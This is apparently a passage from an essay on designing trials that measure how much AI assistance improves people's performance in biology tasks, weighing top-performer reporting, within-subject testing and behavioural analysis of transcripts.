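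**Reporting the best performers** can reveal a capable minority that an average hides, but the top score depends on luck and the number of participants. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of ten people will score 23 points above the mean on average, and the best of 40 will score 32 above it. Quadrupling the sample would therefore raise the top score by nine points even if the model stayed the same. The best assisted participant might also have done best without AI. Comparing the top quarter of each arm would be fairer, but a quarter of a ten-person arm is only two or three people.

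**Testing the same people with and without the model** suits trials of experts, whose abilities vary widely. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many people as one with separate arms. Half of the participants should use the model first, unlike in Meta's study, but they will then use what they learned from it in the session without it, which makes AI look less useful. Testing everyone twice would also turn an eight-week trial into a 16-week one. The design doesn't address inexperience with AI, because comparing participants with themselves doesn't make them any more practised at using it.

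*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by researchers at Los Alamos, argues for describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing only whether uplift occurred. This could help explain why someone failed, which a success rate can't. However, somebody would have to read the transcripts, and Righetti lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of them as an unsolved problem. A developer with a numerical threshold would also still need a number to compare with it.
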